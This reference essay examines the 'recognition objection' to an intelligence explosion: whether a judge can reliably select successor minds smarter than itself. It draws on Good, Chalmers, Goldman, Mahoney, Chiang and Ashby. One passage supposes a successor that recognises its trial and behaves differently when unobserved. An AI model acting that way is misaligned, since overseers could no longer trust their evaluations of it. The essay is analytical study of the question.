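# Recognising and Selecting Greater Intelligence: An Objection to the Intelligence Explosion

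## The intelligence-explosion argument and the step of choosing the better design

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, driven by AI systems that produce their own successors, either by building new systems or by altering themselves. This is called recursive self-improvement when each successor is also better at producing the next. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published the best-known version of the idea in 1965. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have since disputed whether such a process could start, how fast it would run and where it would stop.

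Most of that dispute is about whether a machine could invent a design better than its own. A smaller and more scattered literature is about selecting the better design. A machine that produces a thousand new designs, a handful of them real improvements, still needs a way to find that handful. Some critics doubt that anything could recognise designs more intelligent than itself. If they are right, self-improvement will stall however inventive the machines become.

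### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would then need to make no further inventions, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

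Good had held some version of this view for more than a decade. In a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree, he put the threshold between machines inferior and superior to people at the point where a machine could do its own programming. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a route that began with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a baby, and adding a small percentage to reach that of the baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, and guessed 1978 as the date.

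In every version of the argument, the machine's work is designing or programming. Good did mention "speculation, theory, and experiment" in 1965, but he was describing how people would settle the parameters and design philosophy of the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. He did not say how such a designer would find out that its new machine was better. He came closest in an endnote to the 1962 paper, where he called it an important question when a machine should reinforce itself, that is, strengthen whatever process has just produced a result. His answer covered a machine that sorts objects into classes. It should reinforce the process if the objects in each class also resemble each other in properties that the sorting did not use. This is a sensible check for a classifier, but he did not extend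 it to the design of minds.

On a charitable reading, Good's phrase "could design even better machines" may already include the ability to judge which machines are better, just as an engineer who can design bridges can tell whether a bridge will stand. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) had gone further and treated intelligence itself as a matter of selection. But if designing includes judging, Good also needed to establish the ability to judge better machines, and he assumed it.

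### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for artificial intelligence at or above the level of an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

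1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. Unless a defeater intervenes, then, the world will have AI++ within a few centuries.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as a decision not to build the next system or an effort to stop others from building it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were more likely. He did not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

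Chalmers supported the first premise with the prospect of emulating a human brain and with the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second rests on what he called an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation on its own is doubtful too, because past a certain point improving an emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible to Chalmers, and the premise needs only a modest extension of one of them. Machine learning and artificial evolution already include a way of judging the systems they produce, a training signal in one case and a fitness function in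 the other. Extending them past the human level works only as long as that signal or function still distinguishes better systems from worse ones at that level.

Chalmers argued by induction for the third premise, which is where the explosion happens. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If each system AIₙ creates a system AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ, enough steps lead to AI++. The substantive assumption is what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis needs to hold only for one class of systems and for perhaps a hundred steps.

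In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers, and would therefore set off a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, and Chalmers thought the likely fault was in the proportionality thesis, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

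### One round of self-improvement

Each round of the process has three steps. Something proposes candidate successors, something judges them, and the system keeps the winner and starts the next round from it. The judge may be a person, a model, a test suite, a proof checker, or the environment in which the candidates have to work.

Builders of AI agents already run this loop. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) describe the common pattern: an agent proposes a change to itself, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a newly trained version, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. They write p for the current agent, q for the candidate and V(p, q) for the gate's verdict, where 1 means "replace p with q". They write J for an agent's true score, which is how good it really is, so q is an improvement when J(q) > J(p). The gate relies on a measured score,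 which may differ from the true one. A gate is sound if it never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) discuss coding agents that edit their own code, run a test suite, keep the version that passes more tests, and repeat. After working on such systems, they concluded that improving the agent "turns out to be the easy half" and evaluating it is the hard half. When they kept the evaluation fixed during a long search, the search stalled because every strong candidate came to look about the same.

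For simplicity, Chalmers assumed a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system. This is a true score, and its existence does not mean that anyone inside the loop can read it. The ability to judge designs is part of what he calls the "capacity" to create a more intelligent system. A trivial program could print every possible string of source code up to some length, and its output would contain every mind that fits in that length. Yet nobody would credit the program with the capacity to create those minds, because it cannot tell one printout from another. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists a search of this kind as one of two basic approaches to self-improvement, but explicitly has the searcher select the string that it can prove to be an improvement. The other approach is a system with enough scientific competence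 to engineer and test its own replacement, which also requires a way to judge whether the new design is better.

So a capacity to create better minds has to include the ability to pick them out. A failure to pick them out would count against the proportionality thesis itself. It would not be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, because a defeater blocks a capacity that a system already has. Chalmers's discussion of the thesis does not address this point, and at one place it assumes that a designer has the ability. He answered the worry that gradual improvement might get stuck on a local peak by suggesting that a designer "sees a favourable area of intelligence space some distance away" and leaps there. A critic would dispute whether a designer can see that an area is favourable when everything in it is cleverer than the designer.

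### The recognition objection

The recognition objection, as this reference calls it, holds that self-improvement continues only if a judge can tell better successors from worse ones, so that the loop keeps the better and discards the worse. But a judge lacks the abilities needed to compare two minds more capable than itself. It cannot follow their reasoning, set problems hard enough to separate them, or distinguish an insight beyond its grasp from a plausible error. Selection therefore becomes unreliable once the candidates reach the judge's own level, and improvement stalls even if the proposer keeps producing better designs. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, records an older label, the "bootstrap fallacy", which covers much more than the judging step because critics applied it to the whole idea that an AI system could learn and improve itself indefinitely.

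In a 2015 list of obstacles to self-improving software, Yampolskiy wrote that a system seeking greater intelligence across all environments would have to work out how to test intelligence above its own level, a problem he called unsolved. People who raise this objection may be making claims of very different strength. Let r(x) be the highest level at which a judge of level x can still reliably tell better candidates from worse.

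On the absolute version, r(x) is never above x, so no judge can recognise a mind better than its own. This would prevent an explosion, because machines might climb to the level of the best judge available at the start, presumably near the ablest humans, but could go further only by luck. A judge that could reliably reject everything below its own level would be left with its equals and superiors, so a defender must also hold that a judge cannot tell a superior candidate from an inferior one that merely looks clever. A single clear case of a weaker judge reliably picking out a stronger mind would refute this version.

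A more moderate critic accepts that judges can recognise intelligence somewhat greater than their own, but only up to a ceiling. The simplest case is a test that never changes. Alex Iacob, the first author of the Cambridge work on coding agents, described this case in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026): "The test does not merely measure progress, it defines it". Here r is a constant, and improvement ends when candidates reach it. If each successor also takes over the judging, x rises from round to round and r(x) may rise with it. Progress then stops only if the margin between r(x) and x shrinks to zero at some level. Whether it does is a question like the one the proportionality thesis raises, but about judging instead of designing. A ceiling would cap an explosion, but Chalmers's conclusion survives if the ceiling lies beyond AI++, whereas a ceiling just above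 the ablest human would mean AI+ and no AI++.

The weakest version of the objection is that judging gets slower, more resource-intensive or less accurate as candidates improve, with no limit on what a judge can recognise. This would slow an intelligence explosion, perhaps so much that nobody would call it an explosion. The objection is then compatible with AI++ arriving, just not "soon after". If the first round takes a week and each later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take less than two weeks. If each later round takes twice as long instead, ten rounds take nearly twenty years. Time per round also matters in growth models, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives it a pivotal role.

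When a judge becomes less accurate, a smaller share of the candidates it accepts are real improvements. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is a real improvement, and the judge accepts 90% of the improvements and 5% of the rest. Then only about 15% of the accepted candidates are improvements. If the judge accepted only 0.5% of the rest, the share would rise to about 65%. If real improvements become rarer, as one would expect once the easy ones have been found, the judge has to become more accurate just to keep the loop producing better designs.

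### Four things "recognise" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "recognise". Recognising a better mind might mean understanding how it works and why it is better, and the objection is most persuasive on this reading. Yampolskiy remarks that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain operates, and he calls the possibility that a self-improving system becomes too complex to understand itself the "Munchausen obstacle". It is much less clear that self-improvement needs this understanding. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected to Chalmers that designing a greater-than-human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could come first and the theory later, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route quite unlike that of human intelligence.

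Choosing the better design might instead mean predicting how well a design will perform before anyone runs it. People do this without fully understanding the design when they extrapolate from a small prototype to a large one. Yampolskiy doubts that a system can predict its own performance by simulation, because a complete model of itself would fill its memory and leave no room to record the result. Prediction saves money and avoids accidents, but the loop doesn't strictly need it where trials are cheap and safe.

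Existing systems mostly measure a candidate's performance in a trial. The judge needs no insight into the candidate, only a test whose results track the true score. Such tests are harder to find than they seem. Yampolskiy asks how one would rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, given that almost every change gains something in one area and loses something in another. A higher score can also reflect a narrower gain than it suggests. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, describes a program-repair experiment comparing two search procedures over the same set of permitted programs. One went through the candidates blindly and needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average, while the other learned from its failures and needed about 10. Under a tight limit on calls, the second would score far higher, even though both could solve exactly the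 same 2,187 tasks. Lu concludes that choosing a successor by its score requires separate evidence that the score carries over to actual use.

Last, recognising a better mind might mean knowing that it will in turn build better successors. Recursive self-improvement strictly requires this, and a good score today does not establish it. Yampolskiy's illustration is a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more the gains reach zero. A speed test on any of the early steps would show a real improvement, but not that the gains will soon stop. Iacob and colleagues address this by scoring an agent on how well its whole line of descendants does, as the earlier Huxley-Gödel Machine did, so that a change that helps only later still gets credit. The judge then has to wait until at least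 some of the descendants exist.

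## Philosophical arguments that a judge cannot select beyond its own level

The recognition objection is a new case of an old problem about expertise. For example, someone who knows no medicine has to choose a doctor without the knowledge that would make the choice easy.

### Telling a doctor from an impostor

In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks what use there would be in a "science of science", a general ability to tell knowledge from ignorance that brings no knowledge of any particular subject. He argues that someone with this ability could not expect to expose a false doctor. Medicine is about health and disease, so examining a doctor means checking whether he speaks truly about the sick and treats them rightly, and only another doctor could check either. Socrates allows that craftsmen can recognise others who practise their own craft, but he says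 nobody else can recognise them.

Socrates's argument is the absolute version of the recognition objection, on which r(x) is never above x, applied to a single trade. It is weakest on the treatment of the sick, because a layperson who cannot say whether a treatment was well chosen can still see who recovered and who died. Comparing two doctors this way requires many patients who were about equally ill to begin with, because a quack who accepts only mild cases will have an excellent record. Arranging a fair comparison takes some medical knowledge, though far less than treating the patients does.

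The modern form of the problem comes from Goldman (2001), in *Experts*. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to use to choose between them. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily "blind". Goldman was less pessimistic, and compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is.

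Goldman describes five kinds of indirect evidence a novice can use to judge between two experts: how well each answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, how people who appraise experts rate them, what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right before. A judge of machine intelligence could in principle use all five.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that using this evidence well takes the expertise that the novice lacks. A well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who debates badly. Agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently, and how much scientists should defer to one another varies by field in ways that an outsider cannot assess. Levy concludes that the criteria let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but do not help someone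 who started out trusting the wrong people.

Both complaints apply to AI judges, especially the one about independence. Ten copies of one model may agree about a candidate because they share a blind spot. Levy intends his argument to cover all five kinds of evidence, but it is much less convincing for a track record that anyone can read. He grants in a footnote that deciding between two competing answers arguably takes less expertise than finding an answer, since the person deciding can build on whatever the experts agree about. That would already put r(x) somewhat above x.

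Goldman also draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher to describe how scientists assess one another. A scientist judges a colleague directly where their knowledge overlaps, then relies on that colleague's opinion of a third person. A chain of successors could work the same way, with each version judging the next on questions it can still check. But errors accumulate. If each link is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that every link is right falls below one half at the fourteenth link.

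### Measuring intelligence

A track record requires something that can be measured. Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, begins with what he calls two mathematical quibbles. The first is that exponential growth, unlike a mathematical singularity, never becomes infinite at a finite date: 2^t stays finite for every t, while 1/(1 − t) has no finite value at t = 1. The second is that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale, since the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Walsh then supposes that intelligence can be measured and compared, and moves on to his main arguments. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, put the quibble about scale first in their list of his arguments and word it more strongly, writing that it is "not quite clear how we should measure intelligence".

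Walsh's own version does not undermine a judge's ability to select, because selection only requires ranking the candidates. If J is the true score and f is any strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, then f(J(q)) > f(J(p)) exactly when J(q) > J(p), so a judge that ranks candidates correctly on one scale ranks them correctly on all such scales. The scale does matter to Chalmers's induction, which requires each system to exceed the last by at least δ, and to whether a rise is fast enough to call an explosion.

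The stronger wording raises the harder question of whether agents can be ranked by intelligence at all. Yampolskiy's two programs, one better at chess and the other at poker, cannot be ranked until someone decides how much each game counts. Everitt and colleagues themselves report a candidate measure, proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Once someone assigns each environment a weight, any two agents can be compared, although the choice of weights may decide the close cases.

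The weights often matter less than one might fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave an example with coin flips in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers an essay by Chollet, an AI researcher. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Laplace's rule of succession starts from ignorance and, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, no rule beats the fixed one, but Laplace's rule almost catches up within a couple of hundred flips. On a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the fixed rule does very badly and Laplace's rule soon does well. On a sequence that keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, and a person does better than either rule.

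Someone who kept score of the predictions could rank these three predictors without knowing how any of them works. The more general predictor does slightly worse in the specialist's domain and much better elsewhere, so most sensible weightings of the domains rank it higher. A chess program and a poker program are harder to rank because neither is more general than the other. A self-improving system that traded chess skill for poker skill in every round would indeed make no clear overall progress, and its judge would have no grounds for ranking the new version higher.

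### Chiang's argument

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay for the *New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that nobody has given good reason to believe a clever mind can make a cleverer one. He compares Good's argument to St Anselm's proof of the existence of God, because both rely heavily on definitions. Using IQ as a convenient measure, he says an explosion would require someone with an IQ of 300 to be able to raise another such person to 350, who could then raise someone to 400, and so on. Yet plenty of people have IQs of 130, and some have 160, and none of them can raise anyone from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. Perhaps an IQ of 300 is the minimum needed to raise anyone's intelligence at all. Even then, such a person might only be able to raise others to 200, which would be an amazing achievement but would lead to a plateau.

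Chiang's argument is a serious one about producing better minds, but it doesn't support the recognition objection, because anyone with an IQ test could tell whether a score had risen from 70 to 100. The problem in his example is that the judge has no better minds to select from.

Walsh makes a related argument, which he calls one of his strongest, that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Deep learning became much better at recognising speech without becoming any better at improving deep learning. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that a system superior to people in every domain would also be superior at AI research. But he concedes that this is probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, since nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved in this way. Yampolskiy's answer is also true by definition,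 which is the kind of argument Chiang complains about.

Chiang's other main example resembles Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form that a computer can run. An improved compiler can translate its own source code to produce a faster copy of itself, but repeating the process with that copy yields an identical one. The improvement stops because the process never produces new source code, so here too no judge has failed.

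Chiang raises the problem of the judge when he discusses generality. Someone writing a chess program knows what inputs to expect and what a correct response looks like. But for a program meant to cope with every situation, including ones nobody has met before, he says "you have no idea what you're optimizing for".

The blogger cowtrix argues in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* that Chiang's steps are too large. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might fail to produce a pupil with 350 but still produce one with 301, and fifty such steps would reach 350. Smaller steps are easier for the designer, but the judge would have more trouble detecting them. Scores on an ordinary IQ test vary by a few points between sittings, so a single test would not reveal a one-point gain. On generality, cowtrix replies that an outside observer can measure how well a system handles varied tasks and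 train it against that measure, even if nobody, including the system, understands how it generalises.

Later developments support the second reply. Chiang had in mind programs that play chess or answer *Jeopardy!* clues. Developers now build general-purpose language models and compare them on large collections of tasks, so they have evidently found something to optimise for. It is fair to ask, as Lu did about choosing a successor by its score, how far scores on those tasks carry over to situations outside the collection.

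### A parent that tests its own child

Mahoney (2008) gave an early and unusually plain statement of the recognition objection on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. His post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, listed arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI), including that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". He was asking for a model in which agents improve by their own judgement, which excluded genetic algorithms because their selection relies on an external fitness function. In a follow-up five days later, he specified that the parent must have sole authority to decide which of its children are fit.

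Yampolskiy set out the claim that a program cannot produce a more capable one as a proof by contradiction. If a program that cannot solve some problem could rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting would be part of a way of solving the problem, so the original could solve it after all. The contradiction disappears once solving time is considered. A program that needs a month to build a successor that solves the problem in a minute could not itself have solved it in a minute, so the successor is a real improvement.

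The claim about testing is weaker still, and Mahoney himself gave counterexamples. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, someone who can multiply can check a factorisation that they could never have found. Mahoney's examples were factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, proving theorems that a machine can check, finding a smaller program that outputs a given snapshot of Wikipedia, and winning at chess.

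Mahoney did not think this rescued self-improvement. Nobody has proved that problems like factoring are hard. People believe they are because many have tried to solve them and failed, so solving one only shows that the solver is slightly more intelligent than the group that failed. Even a problem type that is hard in general has many easy instances, and he held that picking out a set of hard ones takes as much intelligence as solving them.

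For factoring, that last claim is false. The examiner knows the answer because it made the problem by multiplying two primes it had picked. It also doesn't need a proof that the problem is hard. To separate two candidates, it needs a problem that one solves and the other does not, and if both succeed it can pick longer primes. Undecidability results rule out a perfect test for arbitrary programs, but a judge only has to compare the candidates it is given. Mahoney's doubt still has some force, because factoring is a narrow skill. A broad test needs many kinds of problem that an examiner can set without being able to solve them, and factoring is unusually well suited to this.

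Mahoney also observed that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. This limit comes more from how IQ is defined than from intelligence itself. An IQ score ranks a person within a population, and on the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a bell curve puts only about one person in 76 billion above 200, so there is nobody to calibrate the test on. Other measures, such as the number of problems solved in an hour, don't have this limit.

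Mahoney had a better point about tests such as winning an election or making a hit film. The voters and audiences who decide these may collectively be more intelligent than any individual, and he asked how such a crowd could test for intelligence greater than that of all humanity. It probably could not if its opinion were the only evidence, but a factorisation can be checked by multiplying the factors, regardless of the crowd's opinion.

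A related argument on his list was that no machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, meaning one whose shortest description is longer. Peter de Blanc, whose message McCabe (2008) quoted in the same thread, gave the counterexample of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its line of descendants is infinite, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some descendants must be more complex. The example shows that a simple machine can give rise to a more complex one, although a higher model number does not amount to greater intelligence.

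### The regress of versions

Factoring and chess don't test self-improvement, but the main ability version N + 1 needs is to build version N + 2. To test this ability, the judge must have N + 1 build N + 2 and then test the result. But the purpose of N + 2 is to build N + 3, so testing N + 2 requires testing N + 3, and no test can finish if each depends on the next.

Version N can get around this limit because abilities tend to be correlated. It can give its successor programming jobs that it finds difficult, or questions it has failed to answer, as long as it can check the results. A successor that programs more precisely on these jobs will probably also program more precisely when writing a new version of itself.

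A judge can gain by selecting on test scores even if they correlate only weakly with the ability to build successors. Suppose that both follow bell curves across a hundred candidates, with a correlation of ρ between them. The top scorer will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the test, and so about 2.5ρ standard deviations above the mean in the ability to build successors. This is a gain of 1.25 standard deviations if ρ = 0.5, and 0.25 if ρ = 0.1. The expected gain disappears only if the correlation is zero or negative. Chalmers considered that possibility, which Yampolskiy reports as the "correlation obstacle": the properties that people want to amplify might not go with the ability to design better software.

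A correlation found among today's systems may also weaken as selection continues, for instance because candidates come to specialise in whatever the test contains. A judge therefore has to keep checking the correlation, and can do so by looking a few generations ahead, as Iacob and colleagues do when they score an agent by its descendants. Because it looks only a limited number of generations ahead, the judge will sometimes approve a version whose later descendants stop improving. It then loses only the time spent on that branch, provided the earlier versions were kept.

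A different regress arises if the judge must itself be judged, as must whatever judges it. Yampolskiy attributes it to Hugo de Garis, who pointed out that nothing higher evaluates a change to a system's top-level structures. The blogger Beren describes a similar chain in reasoning, where choosing a good model of the world requires a model of models, and so on without end. He suggests that the chain may be bounded if the higher levels are easier to approximate than the lower ones. Something like this is plausible for judges, since deciding whether a chess arbiter is honest is easier than deciding which player is stronger. But this is a conjecture, and it seems less secure for a judge that is itself a large model.

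### The air conditioner of 1517

An example in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet partly supports the objection. A person in 1517 who was shown the design of a compressor-based air conditioner could not recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because the design relies on the relation between temperature and pressure, which nobody then knew. The reply uses the example to show how far one mind's solutions can lie beyond another's, but it limits the claim to recognising the solution "in advance of observing the outcome".

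If two working machines were placed in two rooms, the same person could tell which room was cooler. So someone who knows too little to judge a design from its description can still judge it by a trial. A critic may well be right that no judge can follow the reasoning of a superior mind, but this alone does not show that selection fails.

The trial has limits. It works because people in 1517 already cared about heat and could feel it. They would not notice if an early refrigerant damaged the ozone layer, because it would cool the room just as well as one that did not. The trial also requires someone to build the machine first. A judge who cannot read blueprints, and who has a thousand of them but the resources to build only three machines, is mostly guessing about which three to build. The objection is therefore stronger when trials take a lot of resources and when they fail to reveal much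 of what matters about a candidate.

Chollet argued in his essay that superhuman AIs could no more develop an AI greater than themselves than any individual person can. Yudkowsky usually tests such arguments by asking why they do not also rule out the gap between people and chimpanzees. Human intelligence arose without any ape recognising it as an improvement on its own.

### Natural selection as a judge

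Natural selection is the clearest case of a judge with no intelligence. It selected variants whose bearers left more descendants, and over a few million years this process turned an ape's brain into a human one. If such a judge can select human-level minds, the absolute version of the recognition objection is false.

A defender can answer, as Mahoney did in advance, that natural selection is an external test and that the objection was only ever about a mind acting as sole judge of its own successors. This answer saves the objection but limits it to systems that rely on their own judgement without testing their successors against the world. The objection then doesn't apply to an AI system that runs its candidate successors on real tasks.

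The human case also supports the idea that a finite test can select for broad ability. Our ancestors' survival never depended on calculus or spaceflight, but Yudkowsky points out that people can function on the Moon because the abilities that natural selection favoured were general.

One contributor to a discussion of *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a self-improving loop may not need to be very smart or reliable, since mindless processes such as evolution have improved performance enormously. The comparison calls for caution, because natural selection had vast populations and a great deal of time. It could be wrong about almost any individual and still work, because a small average advantage repeated over many generations was enough. An AI developer comparing a dozen expensive training runs can't rely on such averages.

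Natural selection also favoured reproduction, not intelligence as such. Most lineages were subject to it for just as long without becoming nearly as intelligent as people, and only a lineage that did could look back and ask why. The example also does not show that natural selection would have kept producing ever more intelligent minds. Some designs were beyond its reach entirely. Yudkowsky mentions steel bones and wheels for limbs, which have no easy path of small improvements leading to them, although engineers routinely use steel and wheels. This last limit comes from how natural selection generates candidates, and a designer that can make larger changes would not share it.

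### Ranking chess players by results

The effort needed to judge by results is easy to calculate in a simple case. A spectator who cannot follow chess wants to know which of two players is stronger, and an honest arbiter announces who won each game. (Ashby used chess in the 1950s to ask whether a machine could outplay its designer.) The example ignores draws and assumes the games are independent.

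If the players are equal, each wins half the games in the long run. The spectator wants a test that wrongly reports a difference between equal players only 5% of the time, and detects a real difference 80% of the time. Statisticians call these figures the significance level and the power. If p is the stronger player's true win rate, the number of games needed is roughly

1.96 / (p − 0.5)².

A spectator needs about 30 games to identify the better player if that player's true win rate is 75%, about 780 if it is 55%, and nearly 20,000 if it is 51%. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of games needed. The players' absolute level does not affect this number, so judging a match between two grandmasters takes no more games than judging one between two beginners with the same gap.

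This counts against the absolute version of the objection but supports the weakest one. The spectator can recognise a superior player far above his own level, but needs many games to detect small differences. Walsh remarks that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, the system never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. If the advantage over the previous champion starts at 25 percentage points and halves every time, identifying the better player takes about 2,000 games in the fourth match and about 8 million in the tenth. By then, though, the remaining gains are so small that it matters little if the judge misses them.

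Many small gains that add up to a large one are more of a problem. A change worth a tenth of a percentage point takes about 2 million games to confirm, and a system might have a thousand such changes available. The judge can use far fewer games by testing changes together. Fifty of them would add about five points, which takes about 780 games to confirm. However, the good changes may hide some harmful ones, so the judge's assessment of each change is less accurate.

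Mahoney saw two ways the chess test could fail. If the players' survival depends on the result, a losing player may attack its opponent instead of playing on, and the result no longer measures chess skill. And if both players learn to play perfectly, every game has the same outcome, so the results no longer distinguish them. The players may still be far from the limit of any ability other than chess.

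### Work without a scoreboard

Chess gives a clear result within hours, people can repeat it as often as they like, and winning is the players' only goal. Most intellectual work is harder to judge by results. A software test suite catches failures in the cases its writers thought of. A proof checker can confirm a proof but cannot determine whether the theorem was worth proving. Forecasts about the next thirty years take thirty years to score. Each war or constitution happens once, under conditions nobody can reproduce, so even a good outcome is weak evidence that the strategy was good. In philosophy, it is often unclear what would count as an outcome.

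This group includes two tasks on which self-improvement depends. The first is choosing a research direction. A laboratory that spends two years on one programme rarely finds out what the rejected programme would have produced, and it makes so few of these choices that a good record is hard to tell from luck. The second is deciding whether a successor will behave well when nobody is watching it. A trial shows only how the successor behaves during the trial, and one capable enough to recognise the trial could behave differently elsewhere.

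A judge of such work has to rely on the rest of Goldman's evidence: how well the candidate argues, who agrees with it, who vouches for it and what it stands to gain. Levy's criticism is strongest here, because a more capable candidate will also be better at sounding right. The judge can still select candidates using tasks that can be scored, in the hope that the other abilities improve too. If they do not, successors could keep getting better at chess, factoring and code while staying no better than the first version at deciding what to work on, and the judge could not tell from the scores.

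## How a machine can select better than its designer: Ashby's account

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early writer on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), answered a version of the recognition objection in the 1950s, years before Good published his full argument. Ashby agreed with the critics that judging is the hard part. He thought intelligence consisted almost entirely of judging, so his scheme fails if a judge can never select anything better than itself.

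### Ideas are easy to generate

*Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* starts by remarking that any long enough random sequence contains all the answers. A child doodling symbols may write cos²x + sin²x = 1. If each of the equation's 13 symbols could be any of 50, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits can encode the equation. A gas molecule turns left or right after each collision, giving one binary digit each time. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second.

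The child is not a mathematician, because he will just as readily write that the sum equals 2. As he learns mathematics he stops writing the false versions, so he produces less and selects more. Ashby thought a genius is remarkable for "the discrimination with which the possibilities are winnowed". He thought people instead admire geniuses for generating new ideas, which a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can also do. Intelligence tests measure the same ability to select. For example, a child asked to name a hidden toy must pick one word from all those he knows.

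Ashby somewhat overstated how easy it is to produce ideas. Someone reading the molecules' output would have to reject about 10²² strings for every correct one. A proposer whose candidates are right one time in a hundred leaves the judge much less to do, because it has already excluded nearly all of the wrong ones. In Ashby's terms, that exclusion is also selection.

### The critic and the stoker

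Ashby sets out to answer a critic who argues that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, "so it can do no more than he can". This is the absolute version of the recognition objection, and Ashby found it plausible enough to need a careful reply.

Ashby compared the claim that a machine cannot select better than its designer to the reasoning of a medieval engineer who knew about levers, cogs and pulleys. The engineer would have said that no machine can amplify a man's power, because none gives out more work than its operator puts in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. In the first stage, he uses his own energy to lift the coal into the furnace. In the second, energy from the burning coal drives the wheels. Each stage conserves energy, but the second can involve far more of it than the first.

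Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. The directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who then selects the staff. Ashby gives a numerical example in which a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green halves the possibilities, which is one bit of selection. That one-bit choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

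The example is easy to dismiss because the employer could have looked up the number himself. Bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, not how much judgement it takes. And most of the secretary's 15.6 bits come from whoever compiled the directory.

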